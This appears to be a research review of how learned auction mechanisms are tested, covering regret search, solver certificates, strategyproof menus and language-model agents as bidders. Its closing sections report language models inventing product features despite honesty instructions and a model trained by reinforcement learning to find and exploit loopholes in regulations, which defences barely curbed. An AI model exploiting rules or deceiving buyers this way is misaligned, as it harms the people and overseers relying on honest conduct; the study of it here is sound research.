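You et al. try 1,000 evenly spaced bids for each item. For ten items, this takes 10,000 trial misreports, whereas trying every combination would take 10³⁰. The grid may miss the best bid for an item, but the lower bound on regret still holds because the gains it finds are real.

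For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the lower bound on regret averaged 0.00217, but the original search had found only 0.00156. The inequality holds for every bidder and every combination of values, so it also holds for averages over the same test data. The true average regret on those data is therefore at least 0.00217, and the original search missed at least 0.00061 of it. This conclusion doesn't depend on any other gradient search being accurate.

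The proof applies only to the trained network that You and colleagues tested. Rahme and colleagues had reported a regret of 0.00193 for this setting, averaged over five training runs, and the bound for those networks may differ.

A search that reaches the bound may still have missed much of the regret. With five bidders and ten items, the bound for ALGnet was 0.00249 and the original search found 0.00248, but the long search found more than twice as much. The bound is exact when the best misreport changes only one bid, but it can be far too low when a bidder gains most by changing several bids together.

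### Adding up the items

To allow for gains on several items, You et al. add up the single-item gains and call the total item-wise regret. In the two-item example, this is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The true regret could be lower, because the two misreports might interfere with each other. Each single-item gain is at most the full regret, so with m items the total can't exceed m times the full regret.

But item-wise regret can underestimate the true regret. Suppose an auction gives a bidder a discount of 0.1 if she bids low on both items and nothing if she bids low on only one. Neither misreport gains anything alone, so item-wise regret is zero, although her true regret is 0.1. You et al. expect serious underestimates only when an auction is far from truthful, but testers most need to detect those auctions.

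Item-wise regret is more useful as a source of starting points for gradient ascent. The guided search of You and colleagues starts from:

- one misreport that combines the best bids found for each item
- one misreport per item, with the best bid for that item and true values for the rest
- k copies of the combined misreport with random noise added
- k copies of the true values with random noise added
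- k completely random misreports

For RegretNet and ALGnet, k was set to zero, so an auction with ten items needs only 11 starts per bidder. RegretFormer needed k = 80, or 251 starts, before the result settled.

The method was checked on ALGnet. With two items, an exhaustive search over the grid was feasible and served as the benchmark. With ten items, the benchmark was a gradient search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps.

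| Bidders and items | Original search | Benchmark | Single-item bound | Item-wise regret | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 3 and 10 | 1.56 | 4.72 | 2.17 | 6.28 | 4.73 |
| 5 and 10 | 2.48 | 5.24 | 2.49 | 5.50 | 5.25 |

The guided search matched the benchmark almost exactly in every case. With five bidders and ten items, it took 1.19 hours instead of 216.9, about 180 times faster. The original search was also accurate with two items, so testing only on small auctions would not have revealed the problem.

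### Regret and revenue under the new search

These are the main results for the three systems, with the revenue that each auction would earn from truthful bids:

| Auction | Bidders and items | Regret, original search | Regret, guided search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 3 and 10 | 1.56 | 4.73 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 5.17 | 365.80 | 6.18 |
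| RegretFormer | 2 and 5 | 1.54 | 42.55 | 2.46 |
| RegretFormer | 2 and 2 | 0.59 | 21.65 | 0.902 |
| RegretNet | 2 and 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.878 |

RegretNet's regret rose in only one setting, with five bidders and ten items, from 0.00472 to 0.00525. CITransNet's regret rose from 0.00011 to 0.00069 with two bidders and five items, and from 0.00024 to 0.00482 with three bidders and ten items.

With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer's reported revenue is 6.18, which is 0.64 more than RegretNet's, but it depends on bidders reporting truthfully. If the regrets are averages per bidder, as in the earlier papers, RegretFormer's three bidders have a total regret of 1.10, or 18% of the revenue. There is little reason to expect truthful bids when bidders can gain that much by misreporting.

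Revenue would not necessarily fall by 1.10, because part of a bidder's gain may come from winning items that would otherwise go to rivals. If all three bidders misreport, revenue depends on the equilibrium they reach, which You and colleagues don't compute. Their results remove the evidence for RegretFormer's lead but don't show how much it would earn.

ALGnet's revenue claim is less affected. Its total regret rises from about 0.005 to 0.014, which is still only 0.26% of revenue. According to Ivanov and colleagues, selling the ten items separately, each in the best truthful single-item auction, would earn 5.31. ALGnet earns 0.24 more, but making it fully truthful could eliminate that advantage.

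Rahme and colleagues compare auctions using the formula (√revenue − √total regret)², which gives a rough idea of this cost, although the theorem behind it covers only one bidder. ALGnet scores 5.23 with the original regret and 5.00 with the new one. RegretNet scores 5.22, and RegretFormer falls from 5.58 to 2.07. Only RegretFormer scored above 5.31 with the original regret, and none does with the new one. A low score doesn't prove that an auction is worse than selling the items separately, because the formula gives only the revenue that one conversion method can guarantee.

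### Why RegretFormer passed earlier checks

Ivanov and colleagues ran two checks on whether RegretFormer's higher revenue came from a poor search for misreports. In the first, they took the misreports that worked best against two other networks, RegretNet and EquivariantNet, and tried them on RegretFormer. With three bidders and ten items, these misreports gained 0.00178 on average, less than the 0.00222 from those found on RegretFormer itself. In the second, they trained the other two networks to imitate RegretFormer, searched for misreports on the copies, and tried those on the original. Again, they found no sign that RegretFormer's regret was substantially higher than reported.

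The first check can catch a bad search, as it did when it showed that EquivariantNet's reported regret was too low when a single network had to handle auctions of many sizes. But a search on another network is unlikely to find a misreport that works only against RegretFormer. A copy may also smooth out the narrow peaks that make such a misreport profitable. You et al. conclude that a system should pass such checks, but that passing them doesn't show that its regret figure is accurate.

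The RegretFormer network with a regret of 0.366 may differ from the one that Ivanov and colleagues evaluated. For three bidders and ten items, they published a regret of 0.00179 and revenue of 6.121, while You and colleagues measured 0.00517 and 6.18 with the original search settings. This doubt is weaker for two bidders and two items, where the original search gave a regret of 0.00059 and revenue of 0.902, close to the published 0.00054 and 0.908. The guided search still found 37 times as much regret in that setting.

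### What remains unsettled

The study by You and colleagues came out as a preprint in January 2026, and an extended abstract appeared the same year at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The designers of ALGnet, RegretFormer and CITransNet don't appear to have published replies, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests independently.

Some details of the preprint need checking. It describes the increase from 0.00517 to 0.366 as more than 40 times, when it is about 71 times. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, one table gives the benchmark regret as 0.00478 after 47.6 hours and another gives 0.00472 after 4.26 hours. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main findings on regret, but the conflicting times make the speed comparison for that setting unreliable.

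In the larger auctions, the benchmark is also a gradient search. Both searches may miss the same misreport even when their results agree, so even 0.0047 is only a lower bound on ALGnet's regret. Ruling out a larger gain would require exact verification. Dütting and colleagues prove that low average regret on enough training samples carries over to new samples, but the proof requires the exact regret on the training samples, so it doesn't cover gains that the search missed.

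Average regret can also be low even when a few bidders could gain a lot. ALGnet's average of 0.00473 could mean that every bidder can gain about 0.005, or that 1% of bidders can gain 0.47 and the rest nothing. A gain of 0.47 would be worth looking for, since a bidder's ten items are worth 5 in total on average. A test may miss rarer cases entirely. If a profitable type occurs once in 100,000 draws, a test with 10,000 combinations of three bidders will miss it about three times in four.

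## When can a proof or certificate replace the search?

A search for misreports can only establish a lower bound on regret. To establish an upper bound, a tester needs a certificate, which is a proof that no misreport in a stated range gains more than that bound.

A solver can give an upper bound on regret by finding the best misreport and proving that no other misreport gains more. Another way to get an upper bound is to restrict the design to rules under which no agent can gain by misreporting.

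### Writing a network as equations

The goal in a mixed-integer programme is to maximise a linear quantity under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. A solver splits the problem into cases and drops a case only after proving that it can't beat the best answer so far. The final answer is therefore the true maximum, up to a small numerical tolerance, whereas a gradient search can stop at a local maximum.

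Many neural networks fit this form because their units are piecewise linear. The most common unit, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs x = max(0, z). Suppose z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Four constraints and a switch δ, which must be 0 or 1, then describe the unit exactly:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ uδ, x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

For example, let z = 2b − 1, where b is a bid between 0 and 1, so that l = −1 and u = 1.

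- If δ = 0, the constraints force x to be 0 and allow only bids up to 0.5.
- If δ = 1, they force x to equal z and allow only bids of 0.5 or more.

Now let this unit be a whole auction for one buyer, who gets the item with probability x and pays 0.5x. A buyer with value 0.8 earns 0.8x − 0.5x = 0.3x. Her truthful bid gives x = 0.6 and a payoff of 0.18. The solver maximizes 0.3x in each case and finds 0 in the first and 0.3 in the second, at a bid of 1. The two cases cover every possible bid, so her regret is exactly 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.12.

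A network with k units has up to 2ᵏ cases, so the method is practical only if the solver can drop most of them early. It helps if many units are stable, meaning that z keeps the same sign for every allowed bid, because a stable unit needs no switch.

### Certified regret in small auctions

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, were the first to apply this method to learned auctions. They had to change three parts of RegretNet that are not piecewise linear:

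- The softmax, which turns scores into allocation probabilities, uses exponentials. They replaced it with the sparsemax, which picks the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.7 and 0.3, and scores of 2 and 0.4 become 1 and 0.
- The payment fraction came from a smooth curve, which they replaced with straight segments.
- The payment itself multiplies that fraction by the bidder's reported value for what she wins, and both depend on her bid. One version of the network kept this product and used a slower solver that can handle it. The other produced the payment directly, and its training penalised any payment above the reported value. That version still overcharged bidders in about 5% of cases, by tiny amounts.

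They also trained most of the networks to have more stable units. Without this training, certificates for the product version took about two to four times as long.

Each certificate covers one bidder with one set of true values, facing one set of rival bids. Curry and colleagues computed certificates at 1,000 random combinations of values and ran a gradient search of 1,000 steps at 3,000 others. These are the averages for the networks trained for stability, with the first bidder's figures where there are two:

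| Bidders and items | Payment | Regret found by gradient search | Certified regret | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Product | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.2 |
| 1 and 2 | Direct | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 2 and 2 | Product | 0.008 | 0.013 | 5.8 |
| 2 and 2 | Direct | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 |

Across all the networks, the gradient search found between 53% and 84% of the certified regret. The two samples differ, but with this many points, chance would produce a gap much smaller than 0.005. The search apparently started only from the true values, which makes it weak by the standards of later work. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how a search with 1,000 random starts would perform.

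The largest auctions had three items. A certificate took 161 seconds on average with two bidders and three items, and 5 seconds with three bidders and two items. Each added item makes the problem harder because it adds a bid to the misreport, whereas rivals' bids stay fixed. ALGnet's search was accurate with two items and failed with ten, so certificates aren't yet available for auctions of the size where testers most need them.

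The networks that Curry and colleagues could certify were also less truthful than the original RegretNet. With two bidders and two items, their average regret was above 0.01, while strong searches found 0.00026 for RegretNet. The researchers could not tell whether the changes to the network or the tuning caused the difference.

### Checking every bid at once

For a single item, a solver can verify the whole auction instead of one combination of bidders' values at a time. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) does this for bidders with correlated values, where finding the best auction is intractable for three or more bidders.

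Their network gives a score to each bidder and one to keeping the item, and the highest score wins. By Myerson's condition, such an auction can be made strategyproof if a winner who raises her bid always remains the winner. She then pays the lowest bid that would have won. The solver looks for a violation by putting two copies of the network into one programme:

1. Both copies receive the same rival bids, which the solver can choose freely between 0 and 1.
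2. Bidder i bids b in the first copy and wins. She bids a higher amount b′ in the second and loses to j, where j is a rival or the option of keeping the item.
3. The solver maximises b′ − b.

The auction is strategyproof for all bids between 0 and 1 if, for every i and j, the maximum is zero or no such bids exist. Checking this for five bidders takes 25 programmes. Because the solver uses the network's weights, it avoids the exponential number of queries that a tester who can only submit bids may need, though the programmes can still take a long time to solve.

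Guo and colleagues train the network to copy a greedy rule, which gives the item to the bidder who adds most to expected revenue. No strategyproof auction of this kind can earn more than the greedy rule, but the rule usually violates Myerson's condition. A network with two layers of 20 units is too small to copy the rule's fine detail, where most of the violations are, and is often strategyproof.

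When verification fails, the solver returns a counterexample, such as bidder 1 winning with a bid of 0.5 but losing with 0.65 against the same rivals. During training the network divides the item into shares, so the program can add a penalty of 1,000 times the amount by which her share at 0.5 exceeds her share at 0.65. Training continues with such penalties, and the solver then checks the network again. This process, called counterexample-guided training, doesn't always remove every violation.

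The last resort is to repair the outcome after the bids arrive. With the rivals' bids fixed, the solver finds the highest bid at which the provisional winner would lose, and she keeps the item only if she bid more than that. If bidder 1 loses at bids between 0.6 and 0.7 and wins at all higher bids, she now has to bid more than 0.7, so her bid of 0.5 no longer wins. This repair makes any network of this kind strategyproof, but the item may go unsold.

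Most auctions didn't need extra training on counterexamples. With three to five bidders, at least six of ten training runs passed verification without it. On a distribution built to be difficult, the best run without counterexample training or repair earned 0.452, and the best run with both earned 0.463, against an upper bound of 0.468. The network in the better run still failed verification after the extra training, so its strategyproofness came entirely from the repair.

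Guo and colleagues also verified a single-item version of RegretNet with two layers of 50 units. They tested ten auctions with five bidders, and all ten passed. Verification took 21 to 100 minutes, apparently for each auction. RegretNet's average revenue was 2.8% below the upper bound, compared with 2.4% for a second-price auction with the best minimum price and 0.87% for the main method, which used smaller networks. RegretNet had little tuning here, so the comparison may be unfair.

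### Choosing from a menu

A designer can avoid verification by letting the auction choose from a menu on the buyer's behalf. Suppose a seller has two items and offers one buyer these options:

- A: the first item for 0.5
- B: both items for 0.8

The buyer can also take nothing and pay nothing. She reports her values, and the auction gives her whichever option is best for someone with those values. If the items are worth 0.7 and 0.2 to her, she gains 0.2 from A and 0.1 from B after paying, so a truthful report gets her A. A false report can only get her A, B or nothing, so she can't gain by lying. Her report affects which option she gets, but not the options on the menu or their prices. The same argument works for any values and any number of options.

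Dütting and colleagues use this idea in RochetNet, a network that learns a menu of 1,000 options for one buyer. Each option sets a price and the probability of receiving each item. Regret is always zero, so training only has to raise revenue. For two items with values between 0 and 1, its revenue after less than ten minutes of training was 0.550, the known optimum.

With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on the rivals' bids but not on her own. In a second-price auction with two bidders, for example, each bidder's menu offers the item at a price equal to the other's bid, and unless they tie, only one of them will want it at that price. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that every strategyproof auction can be written as a set of such menus.

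Learned menus can sell the same item twice. Reducing everyone's share of an oversold item would not solve this problem, because a bidder's bid changes her rivals' menus and therefore their choices, which would then affect what she receives from her own menu.

Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, change the prices instead:

1. They train a network for each bidder that turns the rivals' bids into a menu, with a penalty for overselling.
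2. They lay a grid over the possible bids. For each grid point of the rivals' bids, a mixed-integer programme finds the smallest price changes that make the bidder prefer an option that is still available to every option that would oversell an item.
3. They require this preference to hold by a safety margin. There is a known limit on how fast the network's output can change as bids change, so a large enough margin at the grid points rules out overselling between them too.

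Suitable prices always exist, because if everything is expensive enough, the bidder chooses nothing.

For two bidders and two items, the basic method needs 10,000 programmes that take 2.7 hours each, or about three years of computing. Wang and colleagues skip grid points without conflicts and keep most of the choices from the trained menus. That leaves 3,527 programmes that take about one second each, or just over an hour in total. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. Wang and colleagues report results for up to eight bidders and ten items, with revenue slightly below RegretNet's.

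### Affine maximisers

An affine maximiser auction chooses among complete allocations, each of which says who gets what. The designer sets a positive weight wᵢ for each bidder and a boost λ(A) for each allocation A, without looking at the bids. If bᵢ(A) is what bidder i claims A is worth to her, the auction picks the allocation with the highest

Σᵢ wᵢ bᵢ(A) + λ(A)

To find bidder k's payment, the auction computes the highest total it could reach by ignoring her bid, subtracts the total for the other bidders and the boost at the chosen allocation, and divides by wₖ. A truthful bidder's payoff, multiplied by wₖ, is therefore

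(total at the chosen allocation) − (highest total ignoring her bid)

Her report can't change the second part. When she tells the truth, the auction maximises the first part, so lying can't make her better off.

Suppose two bidders with equal weights of 1 bid 0.8 and 0.3 for one item, and the seller adds a boost of 0.5 to the outcome where the item goes unsold. The three possible allocations score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, so the first bidder wins. Without her bid the best score would be 0.5, so she pays 0.5, and the boost works as a minimum price.

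An auction that considers every way of assigning m whole items to n bidders or to nobody has (n + 1)ᵐ allocations, which is more than a million for three bidders and ten items. In *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore train a network, AMenuNet, to learn a short list of allocations along with the weights and boosts. The network takes public information about the bidders and items as input, but not the bids, which keeps the auction strategyproof.

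Limiting the search to affine maximisers excludes some strategyproof auctions. Duan and colleagues cite a theorem that, with some qualifications, every strategyproof multi-item auction is almost an affine maximiser, but the difference can affect revenue. Wang and colleagues report that GemNet earned more than affine maximisers in every setting they tried. In one case with two bidders and two items, GemNet sold the first bidder the first item over a wide range of values for which AMenuNet sold her nothing.

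A single-item example from Guo and colleagues shows how large such a loss can be. Half the time, bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 values it at 0. Otherwise, bidder 1 values it at 0.5 and bidder 2 values it at a tiny positive amount. A seller can charge bidder 1 a price of 1 when bidder 2 bids 0 and a price of 0.5 otherwise, earning 0.75 on average. Some networks guarantee truthfulness by making each bidder's score rise with her own bid and fall with her rivals' bids. In such a network, a higher bid from bidder 2 can never lower bidder 1's price, so the seller earns only about 0.5.

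### The limits of a certificate

A certificate applies to the rules in the programme, which may differ from the rules in use. Curry and colleagues checked that their programme's outputs matched the network's to about one part in a million. Guo and colleagues verified the rule that decides who wins, so the auction is strategyproof only if separate code charges the right price. The certificate no longer covers the auction if the seller retrains the network or starts to set minimum prices from past bids.

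Both solver methods cover only bids between 0 and 1, so if the system accepts a bid of 1.2, the network may respond in a way that nobody checked. Most of the multi-item results also assume a bundle is worth the sum of its items. A bidder who needs two items together can't report that, so the proof that truthful reporting is best doesn't apply to her.

A certificate for one combination of values doesn't cover any other. The average certified regret in the study by Curry and colleagues is therefore still a sample estimate, and in some auctions a few of the sampled points had a regret of about 0.1. Like a search, a sample of certificates can miss rare cases where misreporting is profitable. Menus, affine maximisers and the verification of Myerson's condition give guarantees that cover every combination of values.

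All these proofs apply only to one bidder changing her own bid in a single auction. They don't cover groups that bid together, bidders who use several names, or effects on later auctions. The second-price auction satisfies Myerson's condition for every possible bid, but a user whose learning agent bids in it repeatedly can still gain by misreporting her value to the agent.

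## Are language-model agents good testers of a mechanism?

A solver can certify an auction only after someone has written its rules as equations. Most rules that people live under are written in prose, which a language model can read directly. The model can also take part in almost any mechanism without training for it, because its prompt (the text it receives) can include the rules and a request for a bid.

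Researchers use language-model agents for two purposes that are easy to confuse. In some studies, the model stands in for a mechanism's future participants to show how they are likely to behave. In others, it searches for behaviour that gives a participant a higher payoff than the behaviour the designer intended.

Only a search for more profitable bids gives much information about regret. A model that bids its true value in a first-price auction has missed the gain from a lower bid. Bidding below its value in a second-price auction is the model's mistake and doesn't reveal a flaw in the rules.

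### Standing in for human bidders

People make systematic mistakes in laboratory auctions. Many bid above their value in second-price auctions, although this never earns them more than bidding their value would. They do better when the same auction is run as an ascending clock, where the price rises and each bidder decides whether to stay in. To find out which of two formats people will find harder, a designer normally has to pay for an experiment. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; latest version September 2026) tests whether designers could use language models instead.

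The experiment used five models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini reasons at length before each decision, and Llama-3-8B is a small open model. Each auction had three bidders, all run by the same model and instructed to maximise expected profit. The table gives the average distance between the actual bid and the bid that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. "Related values" means that the bidders' values tend to be high or low together, and a dash means fewer than ten usable bids.

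| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First price | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second price | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |

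Shah and colleagues estimated the human figures by fitting a simple distribution to reported averages and frequencies, because published experiments rarely include individual bids. They also calculated how far off each estimate could be. No model fell inside the human range in more than two of the five formats.

Language models also often err in a different direction from people. In the second-price auction, about 92% of people's untruthful bids are too high. Among the bids that miss the true value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's are too low. Only Claude, like people, mostly bids too high when it errs.

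Models match people better on the order of difficulty. The five formats form ten pairs, and in eight of them the same format is harder for both GPT-4o and people. The same is true for Claude and for Gemini in five of the six pairs for which each has enough bids. Shah and colleagues found that the agreement stayed positive when they resampled the bids and varied the human estimates. But they didn't vary the choice of formats, and there were only five. A random ranking of five formats would match the human ranking at least as well as GPT-4o's does about 12% of the time.

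GPT-5-mini, the best bidder in the panel, is of little use for ranking auction formats because it makes almost no errors with private values. In the clock auctions, it wrote out the dominant strategy and never completed the price-by-price procedure. Llama makes large errors, but ranking the three sealed-bid formats by those errors gives the reverse of the human order. All five models also reproduced the pattern of larger errors under first-price than under second-price rules in auctions where the item is worth the same to everyone and each bidder sees only a noisy signal of its value.

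Two further experiments tested the ranking as a design tool. People bid more truthfully in a sealed second-price auction when their bid is described as the price at which to drop out of a clock auction. The same rewording cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. Shah and colleagues attribute Gemini's result to its already being close to truthful, with little room to improve, but that would not explain why its error nearly doubled.

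The second experiment imitated eBay. With a fixed closing time, the winner's decisive bid came in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. When late bids extended the auction, this happened in 2 of 30. Late bidding was likewise more common on eBay than in early Amazon auctions, which late bids did extend.

Shah and colleagues recommend checking language models against known human rankings, then using them only for a first screening of designs before human experiments. Their GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, while a comparable human study costs roughly $15,000.

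Many runs can also give a false impression of variety. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet act as sellers who set minimum prices in second-price auctions. Each model played 40 sellers with the ages, genders and fields of study of real experimental subjects. The standard deviation of the minimum prices was between 7.6 and 11.7 for the models and 23.3 for people, though average profits were nearly the same. A mechanism that fails only when a few participants do something odd could easily pass a test with such uniform sellers.

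### One habit under three payment rules

A model that stands in for a participant should at least respond to the rules. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) collected a short written plan of the model's intended strategy with every bid. GPT-4o bid under three payment rules, including a third-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. With three bidders and uniform values, the equilibrium bid in a third-price auction is twice the bidder's value.

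| Rule | Equilibrium bid, as a share of value | GPT-4o plans that aim below value | GPT-4o's average bid, as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First price | 0.67 | 66% | 0.82 |
| Second price | 1 | 68% | 0.88 |
| Third price | 2 | 60% | 0.88 |

GPT-4o seems to apply a rule of thumb from first-price auctions to the other two. Someone who watched only its second-price bids might wrongly conclude that the auction rewards low bids.

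These low bids also cost the bidder little. In a second-price auction with values up to $49, a bidder who values the item at $25 and bids $23 against two truthful rivals gives up about four cents on average. The size of a model's bidding error is therefore a poor measure of how much money it loses.

The wording of the prompt changes behaviour a great deal. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, in second-price auctions and in a school-matching procedure called deferred acceptance. Each student ranks the schools and applies to the first choice. Schools provisionally keep the applicants with the highest priority, and rejected students apply to their next choice until nobody is rejected. Truthful ranking is best for every student. The prompt stated the student's true preferences, yet the models still put some schools in the wrong order.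 These are averages over the four models:

| Added to the prompt | Average bid error, second price | Pairs of schools in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| The possible outcomes, laid out as a tree | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| A short explanation of why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| An instruction to be averse to risk | $4.71 | about 18.8% |

The rules are the same in every row. Truthful bidding is best for a cautious bidder too, so the instruction in the last row does not justify the extra errors. A tester trying to predict real students' behavior has no obvious way to decide which prompt represents them.

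The written plans are a poor guide to whether a prompt has helped. Bids improved after the explanation of why bidding one's value is safe, but none of the 600 plans repeated that explanation. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans mentioning worst cases from 2% to 43%, with no detectable overall change in bids. About 40% of the sealed-bid plans were also word-for-word identical to another plan by the same model with the same prompt and value.

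Zhu and colleagues also collected plans from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models mostly derived the truthful strategy or simply stated it. A language model graded the plans and found that 45% of theirs explained why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% of those from the four older models. The habit of bidding low is therefore specific to particular models, and a mechanism designed around it would soon be out of date.

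The newer models may bid truthfully because they recognise the second-price auction, which is standard textbook material, and recall the answer. If so, their truthful bids give no assurance about how they would bid in a mechanism that no textbook covers.

### When the participants are language models

People will use language models as delegates in some mechanisms. The designers of those mechanisms need to know how the models behave, whether or not that behaviour resembles a person's.

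Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models in a strategyproof auction, with 30 trials each. One model bid its exact value in every trial. The other did so in 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most. Exact truthfulness is a strict measure because a small error in a bid rarely changes the outcome. Still, the result shows that proving an auction strategyproof doesn't guarantee that an agent will bid its exact value.

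A market with both buyers and sellers is harder, because no simple strategy is always best. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade one unit each in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when the two meet. Their private limits run from $0.75 to $3.25. In equilibrium six units change hands at $2.00, which yields total gains of $7.50. Smith's human traders came close to this within five rounds. Struski and colleagues ran ten markets with each model, and these are the results for the fifth round:

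| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price spread around $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 traders often improved their offers one cent at a time without ever closing the gap. The smaller model from the same company did much better, though Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to measure the effect of model size.

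A platform that expects such traders would want to know this, but it isn't yet evidence of a fault in the double auction. Suppose one GPT-5.4 trader accepts offers sooner while the rest behave as before. If that trader earns more, the others are making a mistake that better software would correct. If it earns less, stalling is a best response and the rules are the problem. A search for deviations could distinguish the two cases, but efficiency figures alone can't.

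Penalties may also fail to change a delegate's behavior. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace in which language models write product listings and compete for buyers. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, despite an instruction to be honest. The platform then lowered the ratings of merchants who drew complaints, which reduced their sales. Explaining this rule in the prompt did not lead the models to correct themselves. They made far fewer invented claims when, after each fall in their rating, they also received a note asking them to reconsider what might have caused it.

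A rational seller would not need that reminder. Yang and colleagues conclude that a rule designed for an ideal opponent need not influence a model that depends so heavily on its prompt. Testing with such a model can also miss flaws in the mechanism, because a more calculating participant may take an opportunity to cheat that the model ignores.

### Searching for loopholes in written rules

A tester searching for loopholes needs a model that tries to do well under the rules, and reinforcement learning can train a model to do this. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models to score highly in 72 simulated rule systems without telling them to look for loopholes.

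Thirty-two of the systems come from real regulations on matters such as drug patents, bankruptcy and airline tickets. Each had loopholes that someone exploited and an authority later closed. Liu and colleagues removed the amendments and used them as the answer key. Another 20 systems are invented, with loopholes planted in them, and the last 20 retell the invented ones as the rules of fictional worlds.

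The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model reads the rules, its role and the scoring system, then writes a group of plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and computes a score. The trained model never sees the list or the formulas behind the consequences.
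3. A valid plan that beats the best score so far earns a reward between 1 and 2, depending on its rank in the group. Other valid plans earn between 0.5 and 1.5. A plan that breaks an amendment earns nothing.
4. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely.
5. Each successful loophole becomes a new written amendment, which the model has to obey from then on.

The last step keeps the search going, much as adding new strategies does in an empirical game. A plan counted as a success if Gemini-3-flash judged that it exploited the same weakness that a known amendment had closed. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs of plan and amendment.

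In the real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes, and 91% of the strategies it produced matched a known one. Liu and colleagues compared it with three methods that had the same number of attempts but left the model untrained. The table shows the percentage of loopholes found:

| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
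| Many plans in one batch | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompts with growing amendments | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolving plans by recombination | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

Training helped most on the real regulations, but even there a large batch of plans from the untrained model found seven eighths as many loopholes as the trained model. The batch did better on the fictional worlds. A model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than one trained on the systems with planted loopholes. That figure is for the best of several saved versions, so it is somewhat inflated.

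Memory may explain part of the success. The real loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, which a language model may well have read. In the drug-patent system, the model's first amendments followed the order of actual reforms in 2003 and 2013, and its later ones were measures that Congress has debated but not passed. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search goes beyond existing law, but proposed bills are also public. The fictional worlds are better evidence against pure recall, since their rules appear nowhere else. However, their loopholes follow patterns known from earlier research, and another language model wrote them.

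The result holds for more than one model. After the same training, two versions of Qwen3.5 and two of Gemma 4 found between 46% and 52% of the real loopholes. No closed frontier model or tool-using agent was trained this way.

### Attempts to stop the search

Liu and colleagues tried several defences, and most of them did little:

- Penalties in the scoring system, up to 20 times their original size, delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found.
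- Less random plans during training reduced the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57% in three high-stakes systems. This was the strongest of the changes to training, and it worked by making the search narrower.
- Limits on how far the model could drift from its original behaviour made little difference.
- When the trained model reviewed its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

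New loopholes also kept appearing despite the amendments, even to the end of training in five systems where it continued for 100 rounds instead of ten. Many amendments fixed particular wording but not the underlying weakness, so the model found another way to exploit it.

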